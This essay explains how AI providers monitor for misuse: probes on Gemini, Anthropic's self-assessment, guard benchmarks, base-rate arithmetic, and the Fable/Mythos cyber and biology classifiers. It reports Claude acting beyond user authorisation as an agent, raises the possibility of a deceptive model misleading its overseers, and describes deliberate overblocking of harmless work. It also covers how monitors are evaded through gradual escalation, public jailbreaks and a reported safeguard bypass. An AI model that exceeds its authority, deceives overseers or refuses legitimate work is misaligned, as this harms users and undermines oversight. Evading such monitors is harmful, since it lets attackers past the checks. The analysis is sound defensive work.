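Google DeepMind has also deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team chose the design. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only while the model processes the prompt. The team picked cyberattacks partly because they are hard to detect, since an attacker's request can look very much like a defender's and somewhat like everyday programming.

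The main problem was long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several whole codebases, but training a probe on prompts that long is expensive because their activations do not fit into the processors' memory. The team therefore wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. It tested probes on long prompts, most of them over 900,000 tokens, some harmless and some with a harmful request among the code.

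The designs differ mainly in how they turn one score per token into one score per prompt. The simplest takes the average. This works for a short prompt, but in a very long one, a few dozen suspicious tokens hardly affect the average. An attention probe takes a weighted average with learned weights. That helps on short prompts, but on long ones the harmless tokens still outweigh the suspicious ones.

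At the other extreme, a design called MultiMax uses only the highest-scoring tokens. It rarely misses a harmful request, however long the prompt, but it raises many false alarms, presumably because any one of a million tokens could get a misleadingly high score. One variant flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

As a compromise, the team chose a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest of these averages. A single odd token is less likely to trigger this probe, and the amount of harmless text elsewhere has little effect on the result.

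| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

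The overall error covers both short and long prompts. It gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are very rare and the team wanted almost no ordinary users to trigger the monitor. It gives false alarms on harmless security questions much less weight, so a provider with many security professionals among its customers might choose a different probe.

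A probe trained on long prompts did slightly better than the selected probe, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The team also searched for better designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. The best design it found had an overall error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's.

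Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate set of data. This helped the typical design only a little, and the choice of design mattered about 13 times as much.

### Adding a language model to the probe

Gemini 2.5 Flash, given written instructions but no special training for the task, had the lowest error of any single monitor in the study. But a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. The team therefore tried a cascade with two thresholds. It accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to the language model.

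This differs from Anthropic's cascade, in which a high probe score always leads to a second check. Google's version skips the second check in the clearest cases, so nothing corrects the probe's high-confidence errors.

When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to the language model, it made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on every prompt. Sending more prompts to the language model eventually made the results worse. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

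None of these monitors was reliable against a determined attacker. The selected probe missed 26% of the test conversations in which a user moved gradually from innocent questions to malicious ones, and Flash missed 14%. Every monitor missed at least some attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks. The team says its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

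Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other monitors because attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final output. Google's results are a reason to be cautious about that claim, though the two companies tested different models on different kinds of misuse.

### Specialised guards and general models

A company without access to a model's activations can buy a guard, a separate product that screens the text going in or coming out. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* presents BELLS, a benchmark for such products, and reports that the specialised commercial systems it tested underperformed.

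The title alludes to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods that use more computation tend to beat methods built around human expertise. BELLS applies much the same idea to monitoring. Many products treat jailbreaks, offensive content and other problems as separate tasks, but the benchmark is based on the assumption that a good monitor needs one general ability to tell harmful content from harmless content.

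It therefore varies how harmful a request is independently of how much it resembles an attack. Someone might use a well-known jailbreak to ask for a pancake recipe. A guard that has only learned to recognise jailbreaks will flag that request, and may let through a dangerous question asked in plain language. A test made up only of dangerous jailbreaks would not expose either mistake.

Other studies partly support this view. In Google's tests, Flash did much better than Flash Lite, a smaller model given the same instructions, which missed 55% of the long attacks. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the three, did slightly worse overall than Flash because it missed more attacks, though it raised fewer false alarms. Eight other sets of instructions brought no significant improvement.

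A poor result for commercial guards does not show that specialised monitors are a bad idea, since Sharma and colleagues' trained classifiers beat a large general model. Training a good monitor may just take more work, or a larger underlying model, than the makers of these guards have used.

### Asking the model about its own conversation

The most capable general model available to a provider is often the one the user is already talking to. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026), Anthropic describes a way to use that model as a monitor. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

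The user does not see any of this, and the assessment does not become part of the conversation. The method takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the whole conversation and still has the intermediate results in memory. A separate monitor of the same size would have to process the conversation from the beginning. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation.

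On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% measure agreement with another AI system rather than recall in the strict sense, so they do not account for kinds of misuse that both systems overlook.

A false-positive rate of 1% would also be far too high for blocking answers, because it would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. Anthropic uses the assessments mainly for offline monitoring, where they help staff decide what to examine first and a mistake doesn't block anyone's answer.

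凤凰网 also reports that, in a test, using self-assessment as a real-time block cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. According to the article, this is because attackers can see which attempts were blocked and keep adjusting until something works. They learn nothing from an assessment made silently after the answer, but by then they have already received the answer.

Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. First, Claude learned to imitate example assessments that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote based on Anthropic's detailed rules. Anthropic then trained Claude on simulated conversations, rewarding it for following the format, detecting and classifying the harm, noting refusals correctly and setting a priority close to the stronger model's.

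The skill seems to depend heavily on the model's general ability. Across four sizes of model, the share of harmful conversations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, at a 1% false-positive rate. In another test, the team removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, and Claude still caught these kinds of misuse almost as often. This is an advantage over a probe or classifier trained on fixed categories, although Claude's other training surely included fraud and hacking.

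An administrator can also make an exception by adding a note to the instruction saying that a customer has permission to look for weaknesses in a particular piece of software. Claude then doesn't flag work on that software but still flags attacks on anything else.

Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. 凤凰网 gives two examples. One business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US clearinghouse for such cases. In September, self-assessment led the company to a group using Claude to automate scams in which criminals win a victim's trust before stealing their money. Finding these serious crimes shows that the older monitors had large gaps, but neither case was catastrophic misuse. Both also involved a lot of activity, whereas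 someone planning a biological attack might leave only a few suspicious conversations.

A model that assesses its own conversation may already have been deceived by it. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small external monitor may understand less, but the jailbreak that worked on the main model has not worked on the monitor. Self-assessment relies on the main model recognising the deception when asked. O'Shei expects companies to need both kinds of monitor, with self-assessment for subtle cases and fixed controls that no conversation can change.

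The agreement figures do not resolve this objection because they cover every conversation the stronger classifier flagged, including those in which Claude recognised the danger and refused. A better test would count only conversations in which a jailbreak succeeded, and measure how often Claude then reported the misuse. The real-time test comes closest, but some of the 54% of attacks that succeeded may have fooled Claude into both complying and not reporting the misuse, while others may have succeeded only because the attackers learned from being blocked.

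Deception by the model itself would be even harder to catch. Self-assessment has already recorded cases in which Claude, working as an agent, did things its user had not authorised. But a future model that deliberately misled its users could presumably also mislead Anthropic when assessing the conversation.

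## Setting the threshold: false alarms, misses and rare events

Most of these monitors produce a score, so the provider has to choose a threshold for flagging a conversation. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous conversations but also flags more harmless ones. The figures below are invented and assume a service that handles 10 million conversations, 10 of them dangerous.

| Threshold | Dangerous conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
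|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.80 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.18% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 500 | 1% |

Engineers often plot a classifier's recall against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. This plot, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, runs from the point where the classifier flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. Changing the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve, so the provider needs a better classifier to reduce misses and false alarms at the same time.

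### Why most flags are wrong

Precision, the share of flags that are truly harmful, depends on the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The top line is the share of all traffic that is both harmful and flagged, and the bottom line is the share that is flagged for any reason.

In the middle row of the table, the base rate is 10 in 10 million, recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.05%. This false-positive rate is demanding, about the same as the share of live traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system would have refused. It still produces about 5,000 false alarms alongside 9 hits, a precision of just under 0.2%. On average, a reviewer would have to open more than 550 flagged conversations to find one that was dangerous.

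Better recall would hardly improve precision. If the classifier caught all 10 dangerous conversations, precision would rise only from 0.18% to 0.20%. Cutting the false-positive rate by 90% would raise precision to 1.8%. For half of all flags to be correct, the classifier could make only about one false alarm per 1.1 million harmless conversations.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) discusses it for software that looks for break-ins on a computer network. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. The paper's introductory example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the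 healthy people who get a wrong result far outnumber the sick.

Axelsson then imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms would be right. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. The problem is harder for the invented AI service, because its dangerous conversations are 20 times rarer than Axelsson's break-ins.

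One person could perhaps check 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep doing it carefully. Nobody had run experiments on this with intrusion alarms, but studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

Axelsson assumed his base rate, and an AI provider has to guess its own, because it cannot count the cases it misses. If the 10 million conversations contained 100 dangerous ones instead of 10, precision would be 1.8%. If they contained one, it would be about 0.02%. Any precision figure calculated in advance is therefore a rough estimate at best.

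### Adding a second check

Suppose a second check examines everything the first one flagged, and keeps 90% of the hits but only 1% of the false alarms. About 8 hits and 50 false alarms remain, so precision rises to about 14%. If a human reviewer needs ten minutes per conversation, the original flags would take more than 830 hours to review, and the remaining ones less than ten. However, the second check misses one more conversation on average, which lowers overall recall to 81%.

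This works only if the second check can clear the conversations that the first wrongly flagged. These are the harmless conversations that look most dangerous, so a provider can't assume that a 1% false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic will hold for them. If both checks are language models trained on similar examples, the second might wrongly flag half of them. That would leave 2,500 false alarms and a precision of about 0.3%, hardly better than before.

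A provider that uses a second check has to measure its accuracy on the cases the first check got wrong. It also helps if the two checks use different information, as when Anthropic reviewed its nuclear classifier's flags as a group.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in network security. Acting on every alarm is costly, but a detector is useless if everyone ignores its alarms. The paper proposes a "waiting-time" policy for responding to alarms. Such a policy may suit decisions to investigate or ban an account, but it is much less useful for a classifier that has to stop an answer while the model is writing it.

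### The safety margin

A provider that blocks answers in real time may decide to accept many false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company does this deliberately in cybersecurity. The classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones that could help either an attacker or a defender. As a safety margin, they also block requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get an answer.

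The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes. If a harmful request scores somewhat lower than it should, the classifier probably still blocks it. The margin also protects against some jailbreaks. Anthropic says that many jailbreaks unlock only a narrow behaviour, and that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only requests that were unlikely to be dangerous.

According to Anthropic's more detailed account of its cyber classifiers, the margin overlaps with what the company calls low-risk dual use, such as testing common encryption protocols or scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. The classifiers also block some ordinary debugging and repair of known flaws, although they are not meant to.

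Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the content is outside the classifier's intended scope. Its biology policy covers dual-use research, so when Fable refuses a virologist working on a vaccine, the classifier is working as intended and the refusal doesn't count as a false positive. The false-positive rate can therefore be low even if the product is useless to a whole profession.

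In principle, the width of the margin should depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a provider considers a miss a million times worse, blocking a conversation is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about one in a million. But that is the base rate in the invented service, so this rule would justify blocking a conversation the provider knew nothing about.

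No provider could run a service that way, and the calculation leaves out other safeguards and the many steps an attack usually takes. But it shows why a company worried about catastrophe might block an entire subject, as Anthropic did with biology.

### How Anthropic tuned Claude Fable

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable is for the public and has strict classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos is for vetted users and has some of these safeguards lifted. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, an older, less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback, and the system tells the user. Users lose less from a false alarm when they get a fallback answer instead of a refusal, which makes a wide margin easier to accept.

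The margin at launch was much wider than for any earlier Claude model. Anthropic knew that blocking almost every biology question would frustrate people, but chose this over delaying the whole release by weeks or months to refine the classifier.

According to Anthropic's early data, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% for the probe-based system, which counted single queries. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of requests, each independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a coding session with 100 requests is 1 − 0.9995^100, or about 5%. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain sessions, so the two systems may still differ a great deal, but we can't tell from these figures.

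Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards. It imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. The company argued that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Fable returned on July 1 with an even stricter filter than at launch.

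Anthropic spent the following months reducing the number of blocks.

| 2026 | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| August, Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | The June launch classifier, in Anthropic's own testing |
| September, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session | The previous safeguards on Fable 5 |
| November, Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks overall | Fable 5.1, in early testing on three Anthropic products |

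The August reduction started from a classifier that blocked nearly the whole subject, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the overblocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped in the middle of harmless tasks. Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, it applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These are different claims, though they would be close if such requests made up most of the fallbacks, which is plausible.

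The September figure reflects both a more precise classifier and a looser policy. Anthropic had begun to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Requests that the company used to block on purpose therefore dropped out of the count, which would have happened even without a more accurate classifier. If the earlier safeguards included the stricter July classifier, as they probably did, part of the gain also came from reversing July's tightening.

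The same release gave a rare measure of how much the remaining blocks reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer and blogger paddo (2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. That is probably about right, since the two models are identical apart from their safeguards, and Anthropic says the interventions likely lowered Fable's scores. But an older model completed the tasks that the safeguards diverted and may have got some of them right, so the gap understates how often the safeguards intervened.

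*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) breaks November's 55% reduction down into about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks. If nearly all blocks were in these two categories, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), exploit writing, and most biology research.

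The 85% and 40% cuts can't reliably be combined to conclude that 9% of the original biology blocks remain, because the measurements come from different models and months and perhaps from different mixes of users. People who kept getting blocked in June may also have stopped asking Fable about biology.

The percentages also don't measure how many dangerous requests get through. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and an update reduces the number of blocks to 450. The company can announce 55% fewer blocks whether the 450 include all 10 dangerous requests or only one. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. Checking that would require measuring how many dangerous requests the safeguards miss.

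### Why misses are hard to measure

False alarms are fairly easy to estimate. Almost all traffic is harmless, so a provider can run the classifier on a random sample and treat nearly every flag as a mistake. It can also have people read the flagged conversations, which are few enough to check.

Misses are hard to find among the conversations that nobody flagged. In the invented example, the first check misses one dangerous conversation and leaves about 9,995,000 unflagged. If reviewers read 10,000 of these at random, they have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Even if they opened the right one, they might not recognise it, because a careful attacker's question can look just like a student's. A provider might learn of a miss if the police traced an attack back to a user, but the harm would already be done, and such attacks are too rare to supply much data.

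Developers therefore measure recall on substitutes, such as synthetic prompts, experts' questions and recorded jailbreaks. The result applies to real attackers only as far as they resemble the test set. Axelsson described an evaluation by DARPA, a US military research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply when testers used attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarms did not rise to match, but Axelsson suspected that this was because the harmless background traffic had stayed the same. A test can therefore overstate a detector's recall and understate its false alarms.

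Small test sets also make recall estimates imprecise. A classifier that catches 9 out of 10 examples has a measured recall of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. Adding thousands of rewordings of the same ten examples would narrow the calculated interval, but the developer would still learn little about how well the classifier catches other kinds of attack.

Another substitute is a stronger classifier's label, as in Anthropic's tests of self-assessment, but both classifiers may miss the same conversations. Suppose a stronger model finds 6 of 10 dangerous conversations and a cheaper one flags the same 6. The cheaper model's recall is 100% when measured against the stronger model's labels, but its true recall is 60%. Agreement can show that a cheaper monitor can replace a more expensive one, but not that either is good enough.

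Red-teaming comes closer to the real problem because people look for the gaps. But finding none only limits how common the gaps can be. If attackers have a chance *p* of success in each hour, the chance that they fail for *n* hours in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic ran an outside bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. By this rule, that result is compatible with up to about one success every 330 hours.

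Even that bound holds only if every hour of attack is equally effective, which is plainly not the case. In only a brief initial period with Fable 5, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, as Anthropic acknowledges. A determined group with more time, or with more skill than the bounty hunters, could well do better than the bound implies.

In another test, an outside partner sent Fable harmful cyber requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. This is good evidence that Fable resists casual attackers, but weaker evidence about people who develop their own methods or work through a long conversation.

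A recall figure also counts every miss equally, although some hardly matter. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates cyber jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they need and how easily others could find them. A jailbreak gets the lowest rating if ordinary tools already provide the same ability, however well it evades the classifier. The scale is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it can only be applied to those someone has found.

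### Verifying people instead of moving the threshold

No threshold can separate some harmful requests from legitimate ones. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can send exactly the same question about a virus. A classifier that uses only the text will give both the same score, so the provider can only answer both or neither.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes adding information about the user. The provider would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof a user needs for each. In the paper's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system would refuse requests in the restricted categories by default and tell the user how to get access. If the classifier is unsure, the provider could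 instead generate the answer, log it and review it before release.

Verifying users in effect lets a provider use a different base rate for each group. If misuse is ten times rarer among vetted scientists than among everyone else, a flag on a vetted scientist at the same threshold is about ten times less likely to be correct, which makes looser treatment of that group easier to defend. But the classifier still has to recognise the subject, and safeguards are weaker against a vetted user who turns malicious or someone who steals a vetted user's account.

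If the provider requires verification only for requests it would otherwise have refused, honest users lose nothing, because they can get verified or accept the refusal as before. Safety need not suffer either, if the checks are strict enough. But requiring verification for answers that are now freely available adds a step for every legitimate user. Wybitul estimates that requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but the estimate uses one company's usage data, and the burden would fall almost entirely on a few professions.

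An identity check costs less than $2 per user, by Wybitul's figures. The loss of privacy is a bigger drawback, because the provider has to connect real names to questions about dangerous subjects, which creates opportunities for surveillance and leaks. Researchers in countries without a recognised biosafety certificate could also be shut out, so Wybitul suggests manual approval for them. The paper is a proposal and doesn't include any tests on real users.

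Anthropic's programmes show how slowly access can open up. At the June launch, the company said that some biomedical researchers would be able to use its strongest biology capabilities within weeks. In late August, it was enrolling the first participants, in partnership with the US government, while other biologists and chemists still had to use its weaker Opus models. By September the arrangement was called the Life Sciences Verification Program. It relaxes the biology safeguards for approved professionals and keeps the other safeguards in place. A parallel Cyber Verification Program offered security workers certain Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cyber restrictions, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos.

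Mythos 5.1 was then available only to certain US organisations, which put equally qualified people elsewhere at a disadvantage. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company has since expanded both programmes and that organisations can apply for Mythos through them. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu reports enrolling in a similar OpenAI scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber.

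A provider can also restrict the task instead of vetting the person. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities, monitors changes and tracks fixes. Pogorelec reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through this product without joining the Cyber Verification Program. They get the stronger model for this defensive work only, and their requests to Fable still go through the usual classifiers.

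## Recognising malicious code and cyberattack work

To find malicious code, a provider can compare the code in its traffic with known samples, which security companies have collected for decades. It can also try to judge what the code and the surrounding conversation are for.

Cyber misuse is common enough to supply real examples, unlike attempts to build biological weapons. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of the cases. Presumably few of them came close to catastrophic misuse.

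### Matching known samples

A signature is a pattern that identifies a known piece of malware. The simplest kind is a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, so this method finds only exact copies.

YARA, an open-source tool popular with malware analysts, allows looser matching. An analyst writes a rule that lists patterns, which can be pieces of text or sequences of bytes, and sets how many of them a file must contain. Suppose a family of ransomware always includes the same sentence in its ransom note, the same misspelled error message and the same odd file name. A rule that flags any file with at least two of the three would still recognise the program after someone rewrote the ransom note.

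Pattern-matching rules should work best when a user pastes known malware into a model and asks for changes. They need little computation, and a reviewer can see exactly which pattern matched. But a match shows only that the code is present, so a hospital analyst who pastes in the ransomware that has just locked the hospital's files will trigger the same rule as a criminal who wants to improve it.

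The main weakness is that nobody can write a rule for a piece of malware until someone has found and analysed it. This mattered less when attackers wrote code by hand, because they often reused old code to save work. A language model can write a new program in minutes and rarely writes the same one twice. The new program may do exactly what a known one does without sharing a distinctive line with it.

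Many existing rules are also written to match compiled programs, the machine-readable files that end up on a victim's computer. Conversations with a model mostly contain source code, the text that programmers write, so a rule may fail to match even the source code of the malware it was written to detect.

### Judging what the code is for

A classifier that reads the whole conversation can flag malware nobody has seen before, or a request made before any code exists. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a technical report that accompanies the models) describes a cyber version of the company's probe-based cascade, in which the probe sends the next stage any traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity.

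The team altered a set of harmful cyber exchanges to imitate the jailbreaks that worried it most, then repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude's coding tool for this kind of task in a 2025 espionage campaign.

This approach fails when the purpose isn't visible. Attackers can split a job into parts that each look harmless, and they can lie about why they want something. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the AI data company Scale, recommends judging the conversation as a whole and giving no credit for claims such as "I am a penetration tester". A classifier that follows this advice is harder to fool, but it treats real penetration testers the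 same as people who falsely claim to be penetration testers.

The cyber monitoring that OpenAI and Google have published for Astra and Gemini has similar parts. Like Anthropic, both companies accept more false alarms for security workers than for other users.

### Why the code alone is not enough

A penetration tester and a criminal can use identical exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) against the same system. Only the tester has the owner's permission, but nothing in the code shows this.

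Everyday defence causes the same difficulty. Defenders scan their own networks for weaknesses, take apart attackers' tools, and remove the hidden footholds that intruders leave behind. Scale Labs, Scale's research group, studied 2,390 real interactions from a US student cyber defence competition. It notes that attackers and defenders use the same tools and technical language, so a single prompt rarely shows which is asking.

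Topic isn't enough to identify misuse either. Oathout and colleagues point out that an explanation of ransomware and working ransomware share a topic, but only the latter can lock a hospital's files. Scale rates providing a working scanner as a medium-severity failure if the user asked to check their own code, and as a critical one if the user named a target.

### Anthropic's four categories

After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish.

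| Category | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Repairing a known flaw | Allow, apart from mistakes |

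The categories depend on how much a technique helps attackers compared with defenders, whatever the user intends. Anthropic blocks some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as ways of avoiding detection, because these techniques could do so much harm.

Debugging malware is prohibited, but reverse-engineering it (taking it apart to learn how it works) is benign. The same malicious code may appear in both kinds of conversation, so no code signature could distinguish them. The classifier has to recognise whether the user wants to understand the program or get it working.

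The four categories leave out much online crime, including ordinary fraud, cheating in games and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these and doesn't consider others harmful.

In Anthropic's own test of the two most dangerous categories, Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale for recall. That is reassuring about the examples tested, but it can't show what the classifiers still miss. Fable 5.1 also blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, though more than the less capable Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The defensive examples came from real traffic to older Claude models, and a language model labelled which sessions were purely defensive. If it mislabelled an attacker's session as defensive, the test would count a correct block as a false alarm.

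### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Looking for vulnerabilities is the first step both in repairing software and in attacking it. The July rule allowed Fable to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find. The classifiers were supposed to block the automatic writing of exploits and "high-uplift" searches, meaning searches for flaws that only Fable or a top human expert could find. Anthropic justified the rule by arguing that defenders usually gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and reports it responsibly, a view the US government has long shared.

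This policy makes sense, but it is hard for a classifier to apply. If a user asks Fable to check a file for security problems, the request doesn't show how well hidden those problems are. The right answer also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

In September, Anthropic adopted a simpler test with Fable 5.1. The classifiers let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but block such searches of compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, whereas attackers often have only the compiled version, and a classifier can easily tell source code from compiled code.

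It is still a rough guide to intent. Attackers can download the source code of any open-source program, and a hospital that wants to check a product it has bought may have only the compiled version. Anthropic acknowledges that the rule will block some innocent requests.

Tests of the underlying model support treating exploit writing more strictly than searching for flaws. On a set of open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 without safeguards found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, and the generally available Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 reached the top grade, which requires taking control of what the program does next, 17 times, and Opus 5 four times. In a test using flaws Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, and Opus 5 in 131.

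These results suggest that letting the public use Fable to find flaws adds little to what Opus 5 already offers, while letting them use it to write exploits would add a lot. Some evidence against the first claim comes from a statement by Anthropic, reported by Pogorelec. It said that, according to an unnamed security firm, every other leading model the firm tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found.

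The classifiers triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so Opus 4.8, the fallback model, did the work. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8. This conclusion holds only as long as attackers can't get past the classifiers.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 was largely about what counts as dangerous help. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. US government export controls barred foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

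Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. It reports that many models less capable than Fable, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable's classifiers were blocking as a precaution.

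This is good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little help. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained with it, and someone trying to cause damage might have got more out of it.

*100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders called on the government to reverse its ban on Fable 5. They argued that the ban disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its GLM-5.2 model.

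On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a limited set of US organisations. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, says these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Fable's new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts that use the reported technique. Anthropic trained it specifically against that technique, so the figure is a poor guide to how well Fable resists other techniques. Anthropic says that when the classifier doesn't block an attempt, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

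Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The old safeguards were the ones Fable had when the US government restricted it.

Some users thought the model had become less capable during its absence. paddo recalls that an outside benchmarking firm took a day to find the cause. A classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, and the model's parameters were unchanged.

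### Complaints from security workers

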